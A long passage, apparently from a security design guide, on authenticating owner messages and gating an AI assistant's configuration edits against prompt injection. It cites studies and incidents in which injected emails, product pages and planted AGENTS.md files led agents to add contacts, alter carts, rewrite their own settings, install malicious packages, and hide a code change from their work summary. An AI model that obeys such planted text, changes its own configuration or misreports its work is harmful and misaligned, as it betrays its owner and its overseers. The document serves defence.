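The encoding also has to keep the fields separate. If a program joins the fields end to end, a sender "44" on channel "71" produces the same bytes as a sender "447" on channel "1", and the same proof is valid for both. JSON's field names and quotation marks prevent this.

### Replay

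In a replay attack, someone reuses a genuine message for something its author did not intend. An injection might cause the agent to cite *m2* again for a second edit. To prevent this, the gate marks *m2* as used when it accepts the first edit. It has to check and mark the message in a single step, or it could accept two edits proposed at the same moment.

An attacker might also capture a message that Mara's phone has signed and resend it to the harness, which would give the copy a new identifier. The nonce keeps the copy from being accepted, because the phone includes the nonce in what it signs and the harness rejects any nonce that has already been used. In a store where only the harness creates proofs, the identifier can prevent reuse in the same way.

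Expiry dates keep the list of used nonces from growing forever. The gate refuses expired messages anyway, so the harness can drop their nonces from the list. Nelson recommends a cache that works this way but keeps it for only one session. The protocol refuses a receipt presented twice in the same session, but its replay check accepts the receipt if someone presents it again in a later session before it expires. Only a person reading the log afterwards would notice. A gate for configuration changes needs a list that survives restarts, because the changes themselves persist across restarts.

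### What each kind of proof shows

The record's last field can hold any of three kinds of proof, which differ mainly in who could forge them.

| Proof | What a valid record shows | Who can forge one |
|---|---|---|
| Unkeyed hash | The text matches the hash stored with it | Anyone who can write to the store |
| MAC with a key held by the harness | The harness made the record and nobody has changed it since | Anyone who can read the key or get the harness to use it |
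| Signature made on the owner's device | A device with Mara's key signed this text | Anyone who can use the key on her device |

With a MAC, the harness also relies on the chat service to identify the sender correctly. If the service attributes a stranger's message to Mara's account, the harness will still produce a valid record of it. A device signature removes this dependence on the service.

### Records without a key

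The open-source package `@disreguard/sig` already offers much of the interface that a message store needs. It signs prompt template files and has a content store for signing chat messages as they arrive. In the README's example, a program signs the text "delete all my files" under the identifier `msg_123`, with the identity `owner:+1234567890:whatsapp` and the channel and phone number as metadata. Verifying `msg_123` later returns the text, identity and metadata.

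None of the signing or verifying calls in the README for version 0.4.0 takes a key, and `verifyContent` needs only the text and the signature object. The README does not explain how the package computes a signature, so the package could conceivably use a key internally, but the documented interface looks like that of an unkeyed hash. A builder would need to check the source code before relying on more protection than an unkeyed hash provides.

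Without a key, "signed by `owner:+1234567890:whatsapp`" means only that some program passed that string to the signing function, so the protection depends entirely on controlling who can write to the store. The basic store is for messages the program does not need to keep, and an agent running in a separate process would have difficulty changing it. The persistent version saves its records in the project's `.sig/content/` folder. A coding agent can normally write to the project folder and run commands, so it could use the package itself to create an owner message that Mara never sent.

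The persistent store also has a risky default. If a call gives no identity, the package uses the one in its settings file. If there is none, it uses the computer's user name, and if that is missing too, it records "unknown". On Mara's laptop, where the assistant runs under her login, a call without an identity could record her user name as the signer. OpenClaw's rule of never defaulting to "owner" is safer.

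The package can still be useful if a builder adds the missing parts. The store should be somewhere the agent cannot write, and only the code that receives messages should be able to call the signing function, always with an explicit identity. That code can add a MAC to each record. The README shows no expiry or nonce either, so the gate has to add and check both.

A second design that does not specify a key puts the hash in the model's context. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes this design as part of a security framework for agents. Its "authenticated prompts" wrap each input in a tag that names its origin, such as the user or a tool, and includes a short hash such as 7c3d0c6d. The software can recompute the hash and reject an input that does not match.

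Neelou and colleagues compare this to request signing with HMAC, a common type of MAC, but they do not say what key the software should use or who should hold it. Their example hashes have only eight hexadecimal characters, which allow about 4.3 billion values. If the hash is unkeyed, an attacker with an ordinary computer could find a different text with the same hash within hours by trying variations. They mention linking a hash to a person's identity only as a possible extension, and they report no measurements. The tags might help a model identify which text came from Mara, but a provenance gate would still need a record outside the context.

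### Keeping the key and the store away from the agent

A MAC is much better than an unkeyed hash as long as the agent cannot get the key. The key should be kept in a separate process that the agent cannot inspect, rather than in a settings file or environment variable, which an agent with a command shell can often read. The agent must also be unable to make that process sign text of its choice, because it could then forge messages without the key.

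Write access to the store is dangerous even without the key. The agent could delete the record in which Mara withdrew an instruction, or restore an older copy of the store in which *m2* is still unused. Either way, every remaining record would still have a valid proof. The agent should therefore be able to read records through the harness but never add, change or delete them.

The agent must also be unable to post as the owner on the owner channel. Suppose Mara lets her assistant send messages from her own chat account. An injection could make the assistant send itself "add this contact channel", and the harness would store that as an owner message with the right account number and a correct MAC.

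An ordinary OpenClaw installation will probably not meet these conditions, because its main session is not sandboxed. The builder has to confine the agent first, for example by running it under a separate system account that cannot access the store or the key.

A harness can sign its records instead of using a MAC. MCP Tool Shop's *Receipts & signing* explains why a tool called prism switched from HMAC to signatures for its records of completed checks. With HMAC, another tool could verify a record only if it held prism's secret key. A MAC is enough when the harness both writes and checks the records. Signatures are more useful when an auditor or a second agent also has to check them, although whoever checks them must still trust the harness about who sent each message.

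### Prompts that inherit their permissions

An agent rarely goes straight from its owner's message to an edit. It usually writes itself a series of smaller instructions first, and an injection can enter at any of these steps. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, extend signing to these intermediate instructions, which they call derived prompts. Each authenticated prompt has five parts:

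> *P* = (text, id, parent, policy, σ)

The signature σ covers the other four parts and some metadata. *P* contains the text, identifier and signature of both the parent, which is the prompt from which the agent derived this one, and the root, which is the user's original request. The software stores no other ancestors, so the lineage information does not grow with the length of the chain.

The policy consists of a set *A* of allowed resources, a set *D* of denied ones, and constraints such as "read only". When the agent derives a new prompt, the software combines the parent's policy with the rules for the tool and the organisation:

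> *A*′ = *A* ∩ *A*(tool) ∩ *A*(org)
>
> *D*′ = *D* ∪ *D*(tool) ∪ *D*(org)

It also applies the strictest of the three sets of constraints. Because an intersection cannot add a resource to *A* and a union cannot remove one from *D*, a derived prompt can have fewer permissions than its parent but never more. Suppose Mara asks her assistant to tidy her inbox, under a policy that denies changes to contact channels. If a stranger's email leads the assistant to derive the prompt "add a contact channel", that prompt inherits the denial and the tool call fails.

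The rule is less helpful when the policy permits the kind of edit the attacker wants. If Mara's request allows the assistant to write to MEMORY.md, the assistant can also write there when acting on a prompt derived from a hostile email. A list of permitted resources is therefore not enough to decide whether Mara's message covers a particular edit. For such cases, Rajagopalan and Rao use a language model to compare the operation with the root's text and score how far it has drifted from the user's request. They class this layer as advisory.

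The software signs every prompt, including the root prompt, with the agent's key. A valid signature on the root therefore shows that the agent's software recorded a request, but a verifier has to trust that software about whether the request came from the user. If the model cannot access the key, the design works like one in which the harness holds the key.

The enforcement algorithm as printed also has a gap. It verifies the signature on the tool call and then reads the inherited policy from that call without checking the signatures of the parent and the root. The paper relies on those signatures elsewhere, so an implementation presumably should check them. Otherwise, a compromised agent could attach a broader policy than the one it inherited, and only the tool's and organisation's rules would limit the agent.

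Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system detected 100% of attacks with no false positives and an overhead of 1.8%. They measured this on "representative attacks" in six categories: injection, obfuscation, semantic drift, context poisoning, tool chaining and replay. For each category, they give one example and the mechanism built to stop it. They don't say how many attacks they ran, which models they used, or how many legitimate requests they used to check for false positives, and they defer the full details to appendices "upon acceptance". The result is reasonable evidence that each mechanism works as designed, but we can infer little from it about attackers who adapt to the system.

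### Signing on the owner's device

In Nelson's draft, the owner signs a delegation receipt with their own private key before the agent starts work. The operator, the company that runs the agent, first shows the owner its instructions and the proposed permissions, prohibitions and time window, all of which the signature covers. The software then publishes the signed receipt to an append-only log and obtains a timestamp from an independent service. The agent may not act until the log has confirmed the entry.

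The receipt contains the permitted and forbidden actions, the time window, a hash of the operator's instructions, the user's public key and the signature. Its identifier is a hash of its contents. Before each action, the software runs up to 15 checks, starting with whether the user has withdrawn the receipt, whether the signature is valid and whether the time window is open.

This would protect Mara from a harness that invents messages, since the harness has no key to sign for her. The harness could still call the verifier and ignore its answer. Nelson acknowledges this risk for a compromised runtime, and proposes enforcement in the operating system's kernel and hardware that attests which code is running. The draft also has the agent run the checks, whereas a provenance requirement needs the gate to run them.

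The checks have three weaknesses that a builder who reuses them should fix. One is that the verification algorithm takes the public key from the receipt itself, and none of the 15 checks compares it with a key that the user registered earlier. An attacker could therefore sign a forged receipt with a new key and pass the signature check. To prevent this, the gate must already have Mara's public key and reject any other.

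The signature check has a related weakness. The receipt contains an encoded copy of its fields, and the full algorithm verifies the signature over that copy but reads the permitted actions from the ordinary fields. Unless the gate confirms that the two match, an attacker could change the permissions in the ordinary fields and leave the signed copy intact. The safest option is for the gate to decode the signed copy and use only the fields in it.

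The draft's main defence against prompt injection is an optional list of trusted instruction sources, such as the user and the system prompt. The software refuses an action if its given source is not on the list, but skips this check if no source is given. The gate should therefore treat a missing source as untrusted. The harness also has to supply the source, because an agent influenced by an injection could falsely name the user as the source.

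The receipts are also quite different from chat messages. Nelson forbids natural language in the permissions because software cannot reliably turn a phrase like "manage email" into a list of operations. Mara could not sign *m1* as her permission. She would instead sign something like permission to write to USER.md, which would equally allow someone to add a malicious line to that file. Nelson acknowledges this kind of gap, giving the example of a user who allows writing to a calendar but doesn't mean to allow deleting every event. Maloyan and Namiot's attestation is narrower because it covers the exact arguments of one action.

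The protocol is an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months unless its author renews it. The current version, dated 13 June 2026, expires on 15 December. Internet-Drafts carry a standard notice that they should be cited only as work in progress. Ryan Nelson is the only author, and his company, Authproof, offers a hosted service that implements the protocol. He submitted the draft independently and for informational status, so it would not become a standard even if published. The draft went through eleven versions in seven weeks. In the first, dated 26 April, Nelson claimed to remove the operator as a trusted third party, but in the June version he claims only to reduce reliance on the operator.

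An organisation that owns an agent may prefer to keep its signing keys in one place. Keyfactor, which sells signing services, describes a central one in *What is prompt signing*. The service signs instructions with keys stored in a hardware security module, a device that uses keys without releasing them. This makes a key hard to copy, but anyone who can get the service to sign as Mara can still issue instructions in her name.

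Device signatures are more trouble for the owner than either of the other proofs. Ordinary chat apps don't give the harness a signature from the sender's phone that it can store and check later. Mara would need a separate app or a passkey prompt, either of which would have to show her the exact text she was signing. That is too much trouble for a change to the length of replies, so a builder can use a MAC for ordinary messages and require a device signature only for the gated edits that could do the most harm, such as connecting a new account or installing a skill. The gate then needs a rule that says which proof each kind of edit requires, and that the agent cannot change.

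## Checking that the cited message authorises the edit

A valid record in the message store shows that Mara wrote *m2* and when she sent it, but not whether "yes, go ahead" authorises a new contact channel. For every edit, the gate has to check whether the cited message authorises it. The gate can't rely on the agent's claim that it does, because a stranger's email may have prompted the edit.

### The gate, step by step

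The gate runs each time the agent tries to change a locked or gated entry:

1. The harness intercepts the write and hands it to the gate, along with the message identifier the agent cites. The gate refuses any change to a locked entry at once.
2. The gate makes the edit on a copy of the entry and compares the copy with the original to get the exact change.
3. It looks up the cited message in the store. It refuses the edit if the agent cited nothing or the identifier doesn't exist.
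4. It checks the record's proof and confirms that the sender is on the list of owner accounts.
5. It refuses the edit if the message has expired, if Mara has withdrawn it, or if an earlier edit has used it up.
6. It decides whether the message covers the change from step 2.
7. If so, the gate saves the copy and marks a single-use message as used, in one operation. Otherwise the entry stays as it was. A check that crashes or times out counts as a refusal.

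Step 2 is needed because a field's name may not show what an edit changes. In the agent that Hossain and Mahmud studied, the list of accounts that may message the agent is part of a larger value describing its chat channels, and the agent can change the list only by replacing that whole value. If an edit added an account, a gate that checked only field names would treat it as an ordinary update to the channels. Comparing the old and new values reveals the added account.

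All seven steps have to run in code outside the model, because the model has read the stranger's email and the gate must not depend on anything the email could have influenced. The agent supplies an edit and an identifier. It may also give a reason, but the reason does not count towards approval. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a procedure for this. The agent fills in a form stating what its action will do and why, and a server compares each statement with facts it holds itself. A contradiction leads to refusal, and an uncertain statement leads to human review. A correct statement gives the agent no new permissions.

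Zhu and Wang's system gave the intended answer in all 136 test scenarios, but they wrote the scenarios themselves, so the result mainly shows that the code follows its specification. Two of their design rules are still useful here. The server gives the model only a coarse error, because a detailed one would help an attacker find a request that passes. If a person approves an action later, the server must reload the current facts and decide again before acting. Mara might take an hour to answer, and the file could have changed by then.

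The gate reads Mara's words from the store, not from the agent's context. This matters because of compaction, in which a model summarises the older turns of a long session. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and in every one the harness inserted the summary as a user message. In their example, a banking agent reads a transaction containing an instruction to pay an attacker. Progent, a defence that derives the permitted actions from the user's request, blocks the payment. The summary then lists the blocked payment as unfinished work, and Progent treats the summary as a new request and permits the payment.

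Fei and colleagues' remedy resembles steps 3 to 5. The harness attaches a MAC to each user message on arrival, and the part that grants permissions receives only those messages, word for word and in order, while the agent carries on with the summary. The harness also keeps a count of the messages, so nobody can leave out a later one in which the user cancelled something. In 40 attacked episodes with this remedy, no attacker action went through. For the same reason, step 6 of a configuration gate should also cover what Mara wrote after the cited message, and treat "Actually, forget that" as a withdrawal even if she never pressed a button marked withdraw.

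### A genuine message cited for the wrong edit

Suppose the assistant asks Mara whether to move her dentist appointment to Friday, and she replies "yes, go ahead" (*m2*). A minute later the assistant opens the stranger's email, which asks it to add a chat bot as a contact channel, "as agreed". The assistant proposes the edit and cites *m2*.

The identifier exists. The MAC is correct, so nobody has altered the text. The message came from Mara's account two minutes ago, and she hasn't withdrawn it. No earlier edit has used it up, because moving an appointment doesn't change the configuration and so never reached the gate. Steps 3 to 5 all pass, and they would also pass if Mara had signed the message on her phone.

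An agent that believes the stranger's email can search its context for the owner message that best fits the edit and cite that, and Mara sends it many messages a day. The stranger didn't need to break any cryptography or know any identifiers.

The record of *m2* includes the question Mara was answering, so the gate can let a bare "yes" authorise only the change that question proposed. The harness should store the proposed change itself, because the agent writes the question and could describe one edit while preparing another. This rule doesn't cover messages that make their own request. For example, the agent could cite *m1*, about short replies, to justify an entry that shortens replies and also does something else.

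### Four ways to bind a message to an edit

**Any valid citation.** Here the gate skips step 6. It stops edits when the agent has no owner message to cite, such as in a background run on a day when Mara hasn't written. It misses every misused citation, so it stops very little on a busy day, when the agent has many messages to cite. It adds no work for the owner.

In a structured grant, Mara uses a form or a command instead of a sentence, and her message names the file, the field and the new value. Ordinary code can then do step 6 by comparing the edit with the message. *MutMem-V2* (2026), a design for signed changes to agent memory, binds each change to the person, their grant, the path, the exact request, a nonce and a signing time.

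The grant has to name the field as well as the value. *PerMIT* (2026), another scheme for protecting memory, accepts any value the user typed, and acknowledges in its proof that the value then counts at every sensitive tool, including tools the user never had in mind. If Mara had once typed the name of the stranger's bot to ask who it was, such a rule would treat the name as coming from her. A specific structured grant misses few unauthorised edits, but Mara has to know which setting she wants, and people mostly tell an assistant what is bothering them instead.

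**A judge model**, separate from the agent, reads the owner's message and the exact change, and decides whether the message authorises the change. Mara can keep writing ordinary sentences, and the extra model call adds little computation overall because configuration edits are rare. The judge should see neither the stranger's email nor the agent's reason for the edit. But it has to see the proposed text, which the stranger may have written. An entry ending "Mara confirmed this on Monday" could mislead the judge as well as the agent. Qu and colleagues make the same objection to TaskShield, a defence in which a model checks each tool call against the user's goal. They argue that an attacker who adapts to the checker may still deceive it.

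**Owner approval of the exact change.** The gate shows Mara the change and requests her approval. As in Maloyan and Namiot's attestation, her approval contains a hash of the exact edit, here including the entry's old version. The gate checks that her message covers an edit by comparing the two hashes, and saves the edit only if they match. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes a Microsoft specification of this kind, in which an approval works once, any failed check blocks the action, and a language model's output can't stand in for a person's approval. The gate still can't verify that Mara read what she approved, and an attacker may be able to make the approval screen misleading. Every edit also interrupts Mara, and edits proposed during a background run have to wait for her approval.

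The table applies all four to the same five edits. It uses two new messages from Mara, *m5* ("connect my work calendar") and *m6* ("stop waking me up at night"). The entries for the judge model are expectations, since nobody has run this comparison.

| Proposed edit | Wanted? | Any valid citation | Structured grant | Judge model | Approval of the exact change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save "keep replies under 100 words", citing *m1* | Yes | Accepts | Accepts only if Mara used the form | Should accept | Accepts once Mara confirms |
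| Add the stranger's chat bot, citing *m2* | No | Accepts | Refuses | Should refuse | Mara sees an unknown bot and can decline |
| Save "keep replies under 100 words and don't mention payments", citing *m1* | No | Accepts | Refuses, because the value differs | May overlook the addition | Mara can decline if she reads to the end |
| Connect a calendar address taken from a stranger's email, citing *m5* | No | Accepts | Refuses if the grant names the right address | May accept, because she did ask for a calendar | Mara has to notice that the address is wrong |
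| Silence notifications from 22:00 to 07:00, citing *m6* | Yes | Accepts | Refuses, because she named no hours | Should accept | Accepts once Mara confirms |

No single binding gets all five cases right without asking Mara. A builder can instead choose the check according to how much harm an edit could do. The judge decides on preferences such as reply length and sends uncertain cases to Mara. New accounts, skills and payment details always need her approval of the exact change. Structured grants suit settings that already have a form in the app. If two checks apply to the same edit, the stricter result should apply. Zhu and Wang combine their checks the same way.

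### Checking where each value came from

The calendar edit is the hardest of the five to catch, because Mara did ask for a calendar and only the address is wrong. Wang, Li and Tian built AuthGraph to defend against errors of this kind (*Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, 2026). It compares a graph of what the user authorised with a graph of what the agent did.

A planning model builds the authorisation graph from only the user's request and the list of tools. The graph lists the tools the task should need, in order, and where each sensitive value may come from. A second model builds another graph from the agent's actual run. Its input includes the injected text, which may make this graph wrong, so the comparison uses the graph only for the sequence of tool calls and looks up values in the tools' original output.

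In their example, a user asks the agent to book a flight and a hotel for a conference. A hotel listing contains a planted line recommending the flight code EVIL-123. Booking a flight is part of the plan, so a check on tool names would allow it. But the plan also requires the flight code to come from the flight search, which returned only FL-456 and FL-789, so the checker blocks the booking.

Wang, Li and Tian tested AuthGraph on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 629 injection scenarios, and on AgentDyn, which has more open-ended tasks. The table gives their results for AuthGraph and two of the rival defences, with an agent running on GPT-4o. CaMeL plans from the user's request and restricts where data may flow. SecAlign is a model trained to ignore injected instructions.

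| Defence | AgentDojo: attacks that succeed | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: tasks completed under attack | AgentDyn: attacks that succeed | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 79% | 54% | 39% | 53% |
| AuthGraph | 1% | 76% | 58% | 2% | 51% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 53% | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| SecAlign | 2% | 76% | 74% | 9% | 55% |

Without the check on where values came from, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 18% of the time instead of 1%. AuthGraph took 1.87 times as long as the undefended agent and used about four times as many tokens. On AgentDojo, SecAlign let through only slightly more attacks than AuthGraph and completed considerably more tasks under attack, so AuthGraph's lead is clearer on AgentDyn. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and newer ones may respond differently to these injections.

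The paper's abstract says that injections cannot possibly influence the authorisation graph, but this is true only of the first plan. For a request like "reply to the urgent emails", AuthGraph has to plan again after reading the emails, and it shows their contents to the planner. From then on, only a list of permitted tools, fixed in advance, limits what an injection can add to the plan.

A configuration gate can use the same idea more easily, because it judges one edit at a time and seldom needs a second plan. A model could work out from *m5* alone that Mara wants one calendar connected and that its address must come from her own messages or her employer's directory. Ordinary code would then search those sources for the proposed address and refuse the edit, because the stranger's address appears in neither. AuthGraph offers no protection if the attacker has altered an approved source, in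 this case the directory. It also does not cover requests such as "do what the email says", in which the owner authorises the agent to follow someone else's text.

### What signed payments show about a misled choice

Valid signatures on decisions the user didn't make are already a problem in one payment system, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). AP2 lets a software agent shop for someone using three signed documents: the user's intent, the cart and the payment. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) attacked AP2 through merchants' product descriptions.

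The researchers tested three attacks on the small Gemini models that AP2's sample agents use or are moving to. In the first, the description contained an instruction to look up another customer's payment methods, which worked in 90% of 50 trials. In the second, it contained an instruction to alter the cart, for example by adding an item or raising a price, which worked in 56% of 50 trials. In the third, it contained no instruction, only the claim that the cheaper product had been discontinued and replaced by a more expensive one. The agent chose the more expensive product in 73.3% of 90 trials on the newer model, but in 23.3% on the older one. The first two rates come from the last of three rounds of rewording; in the first round they were 32% and 14%.

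Their defence, A-VIP, treats the signed intent as a grant of permission and checks that each later step stays within it. The server takes the customer's identity from the login session, so the agent can't choose whose payment methods it looks up. Code compares every line of the cart with the listing the agent was shown. This comparison caught all seven kinds of altered cart in the tests, with no false alarms, because it checks prices and identities and doesn't have to interpret text.

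None of this helps against the false statement of fact. The comparison rejected none of the 68 carts that resulted from that attack, since each contained a real product at its listed price. A-VIP therefore prompts the user to confirm whenever the cart costs more than the cheapest product that meets the request. That rule necessarily flagged all 68, because every promoted product cost more than the cheapest match. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a premium product with no stated budget, but none of the 8 that included one.

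Configuration edits can go wrong in the same way. Mara writes "install a better weather skill", and the assistant reads on a web page that the well-known one has been withdrawn and replaced by another. It installs the replacement and cites her message. The edit matches her request, and the skill is on the registry under that name. Comparing the message with the edit reveals no problem, because the attacker influenced which skill the assistant chose, and the assistant recorded that choice accurately. The gate can only show Mara the choice or hold the assistant to a limit she set beforehand, such as "only from publishers I already use". Like the budget, this limit saves her a question and still blocks the skill from the unfamiliar publisher.

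A gate also shouldn't copy AP2's default for missing limits. AP2 lets a user attach limits to a purchase, but its software treats an empty list as satisfied, and one of its two sample agents attaches none. A configuration grant that names no field or value should permit nothing.

### Whether the gate needs to know who asked

Some engineers would leave out the cited message. An article published by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, argues that a check should test only whether an action is permitted, regardless of why the agent proposed it. Attackers can disguise an instruction in endless ways, but code can determine definitively whether a payment exceeds a limit. In the article's example, an agent tries to approve an invoice for $1,200,000, and a fixed rule capping invoices at $50,000 blocks the payment however thoroughly someone has deceived the agent. The check has to be ordinary code because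 a second model would be vulnerable to the same deception.

A fixed policy is enough for much of an agent's configuration. The locked class is one such policy, and it stops the approval prompts from being switched off no matter who asks. Fixed limits also work when every permitted value is harmless. If reply length must be between 20 and 500 words, a stranger who changes it can do little harm. A builder should apply these rules before looking at any message, because they take little computation and no wording can get round them.

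A permitted action can still serve an attacker, as the article's opening case shows. In 2025, researchers at the security company Noma hid instructions in a web form that Salesforce's agent would later process, and the agent sent customer data to an outside server. The server's domain was on Salesforce's list of trusted addresses, but its registration had lapsed and the researchers had bought it for about five dollars. A rule that checked only whether the destination was permitted would have allowed the transfer.

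Free text is harder still for a fixed policy, since an entry such as "refunds go out every Friday" reads the same whoever wrote it. Fei and colleagues prove how little any check can do with the text alone. Let *P*(L) be the distribution of everything the check reads when a legitimate source wrote the entry, and *P*(A) the distribution when the attacker wrote it. Let *p*(L) and *p*(A) be the probabilities that the check accepts the entry in each case. Then

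> *p*(L) − *p*(A) ≤ TV(*P*(L), *P*(A))

TV, the total variation distance, measures how well anyone could tell the two distributions apart. It is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they are the same. An attacker who copies the style and typical values of genuine entries brings TV close to 0, and the check then accepts planted entries about as often as genuine ones. If it accepts 95% of Mara's preferences, it will accept about 95% of the stranger's imitations. A more capable model can't do better if it reads only the same text.

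Provenance gives the check information that an attacker can't write. Fei and colleagues tested this in a case where the user had stated which account to pay and asked the agent to pay the rent, while a notice planted by an attacker mentioned another account as plain data. When Progent derived its permissions from a summary of the conversation, it allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one model writing the permissions and 59% with another. It never did so when it used only the user's authenticated words. This protection covers only values the user stated, so if the user leaves the account to be read from a document, the check again needs a way to determine which documents to trust.

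According to the O'Reilly article, some decisions are pure judgement that no rule can express, and these call for reversible actions and human review. Most decisions about what goes into MEMORY.md are of that kind. A fixed policy could refuse all such entries, but under Wang, Tu and colleagues' file protection, almost no legitimate update got through unasked. The sensible order is to apply a fixed policy first, then check the provenance of whatever it allows.

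### Writes that never reach the gate

The gate checks only the edits that the harness sends to it. Edits made through a command shell bypass it, as they bypassed Hossain and Mahmud's check, and the agent may be able to give itself a shell. In the runtime they studied, the agent is allowed to enable the shell in its own settings, and in the current version the shell becomes usable in the same session. A gate should therefore treat adding any tool that can write files as one of the most harmful edits. The operating system should also deny the agent's account write access to configuration files, since only the gate's own process needs it.

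Other programs can also write to these files without the agent proposing anything. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which reads project instructions from AGENTS.md. The testers wrote a malicious code library, included it in a small project, and asked Codex to change a greeting. When the project was built, the library checked for a setting that exists only in Codex's environment and, on finding it, wrote a new AGENTS.md. Following the new file's instructions, Codex inserted a five-minute delay into the program and tried to keep this out of its summary of the work.

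OpenAI replied that the attack adds no significant risk beyond that of a compromised library, and NVIDIA agrees that the attacker could already run code. But AGENTS.md also lets the attacker instruct the agent, which may have access the library lacks. A gate on the agent's edits would have had nothing to check, because Codex never edited AGENTS.md.

### Checking files again when they load

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes a case that came to light in October 2026. The company's software stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing `function-color`, a package known to be malicious. The instruction to install it was in an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, outside any project, and was disguised as ordinary engineering guidelines. A web page can save a file to that folder without a click, and the researchers built a page that did so. Nobody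 knows how this particular file got there. Forever Security sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in raising alarm, but it ran the attacker's actual file on an isolated machine and the attack worked.

According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), Codex follows instructions in such a file only in folders it trusts, which include Downloads if the user has worked there before. When the researchers opened Codex in the folder and gave it any task, it first changed its own settings and then installed the package. This happened in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless program in place of the real package. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that Codex added a server labelled "project tools" to `~/.codex/config.toml`. That file applies to the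 whole computer, so every later session in any folder runs the attacker's command.

The researchers wrote a different file for Claude Code, which was harder to deceive. The file presented a settings change as a connection to a company's internal gateway, but the change sent the agent's requests, with the user's login token, to a server the researchers controlled. Claude Code made the change about half the time.

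The Codex attack involved two configuration changes. Codex edited `config.toml` itself, and a gate would have blocked that edit because the user had asked for an unrelated task and had sent no message authorising the edit. The arrival of AGENTS.md in the folder was also a configuration change, since Codex loads that file as instructions, but no gate on the agent's edits could have detected it.

The harness can catch such a file by checking it before loading it. Each time the gate accepts an edit, it records the file's path and the hash of its new contents in a list that the agent cannot write to. Before loading any instruction file, the harness computes the file's hash and looks for the path and hash in the list. If they match an entry, the file goes into the context as instructions. Otherwise, the harness loads the last approved version or nothing, and shows Mara the difference. The AGENTS.md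 in Downloads would have had no entry, so Codex would have started without it.

The list should include the path so that approval for a file in one folder doesn't still apply if the file is moved to another. The harness has to read the file once and use the same bytes for the hash and the context, because another program could change the file between two reads. It has to check at every load, not only when a session starts, since NVIDIA's library wrote its file in the middle of a task. The same check would have stopped the Windows task in the Zenity Labs demonstration from changing what the agent loaded. The task could have kept rewriting SOUL.md, but the harness would have kept loading the approved copy.

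Checking at load makes extra work for the owner. If Mara edits SOUL.md by hand, the hash no longer matches and she has to approve her own change through a route the agent can't use. On a shared software project, colleagues often update AGENTS.md, and each update would stop the agent until someone read it. A team could instead accept changes that a named maintainer has signed, which would make the maintainer an owner for that file.

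A file that fails the check can still do harm if the agent opens it as an ordinary document, because its text enters the context like any stranger's email and the agent may believe it. But any configuration edit the text prompts must still go through the gate, which requires a message from Mara that covers that edit.

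## Handling text that others wrote and the owner or agent passed on

Text written by outsiders can reach the authentication check as if it came from the owner or the agent. The owner may forward or paste a stranger's words in her own message, or the agent may summarise them and later treat the summary as its own knowledge. Researchers call this laundering, because the text gains authority its source never had.

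### What a covering line authorises

In *m3*, Mara forwards a supplier's email with the words "please handle this". Suppose the email announces new bank details and adds, further down, that the assistant should pay this supplier's invoices without asking.

If the harness stores *m3* as one block of text from Mara's account, every sentence in it counts as hers. The assistant could propose a standing rule to pay these invoices without asking, and the gate would find a sentence requesting exactly that in an authenticated owner message. The harness should therefore store the message in parts:

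| Part of *m3* | Author | How the gate may use it |
|---|---|---|
| "please handle this" | Mara | To decide whether she authorised an edit |
| Body of the email | The supplier, unverified | To look up a value that Mara's own words point to |
| Attached invoice | The supplier, unverified | The same |

The proof has to cover the parts together with their labels, so that nobody can later move a sentence from the supplier's part into Mara's. Such a proof shows that Mara forwarded the email, but not that she agrees with it.

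When Mara wrote "Please handle this", she asked the assistant to deal with an email, not to save anything to memory. The gate therefore refuses both the new bank details and the payment rule unless she confirms them. An owner endorses text that someone else wrote by explicitly giving it authority. If Mara had written "save their new bank details", she would have endorsed the account number but not the payment rule. The gate would still show her the number before saving it, as it does with all payment details.

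*SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a similar message. A user, Alice, asks her assistant to remember that her team buys only EU-hosted services and to summarise a pasted review of password managers. The review contains a hidden line with a claim that her team has approved a product called LockNest and an instruction to remember this.

The memory system SAFE-Mem labels each sentence by the channel it came through. A model then reads only Alice's sentences to decide whether she asked the system to keep something. She asked once, so the system stores the EU requirement as a rule with her authority. It stores the LockNest approval as a description of what the page claimed. Weeks later, the assistant can use that description to answer a question about the review, but not to choose a password manager for the team.

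Alice could also endorse part of a document, for example by asking the assistant to keep the settings in it. SAFE-Mem gives those settings only the level of authority her request names, so a request to remember a preference can't turn a line of the document into a permission. When Li and colleagues paired genuine requests to remember something with hostile documents, the requests never raised the authority of the hostile text.

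All of this depends on knowing where the owner's words end. Chat apps usually mark forwarded messages and attachments in the data they send, so the harness can use those marks to find the boundary. It shouldn't look for the boundary in the text itself, because a supplier could write a fake "end of forwarded message" line and continue in Mara's style.

Pasted text is harder to handle because if Alice pastes the review into the same box as her request, the harness may receive a single string from her account, and the hidden line would get her authority. SAFE-Mem assumes that the software running the agent records which text is the user's and which is an attachment. Its main tests supply the two separately, so they don't show how well it would find the boundary itself. A builder could compare long passages with pages and emails the agent has already opened, or give the app a separate box for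 quoted material. If neither shows who wrote the text, the gate can show Mara the sentence it is relying on and ask whether she wrote it.

### What survives a summary

Text that others wrote is harder to notice when an agent passes it on than when its owner does, since nobody has to forward anything. Summarising the text removes many of an attacker's instructions. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Zombie Agents* with web agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. The agents read poisoned pages during ordinary tasks, then carried out 20 unrelated tasks while the researchers counted how often they obeyed the planted instructions.

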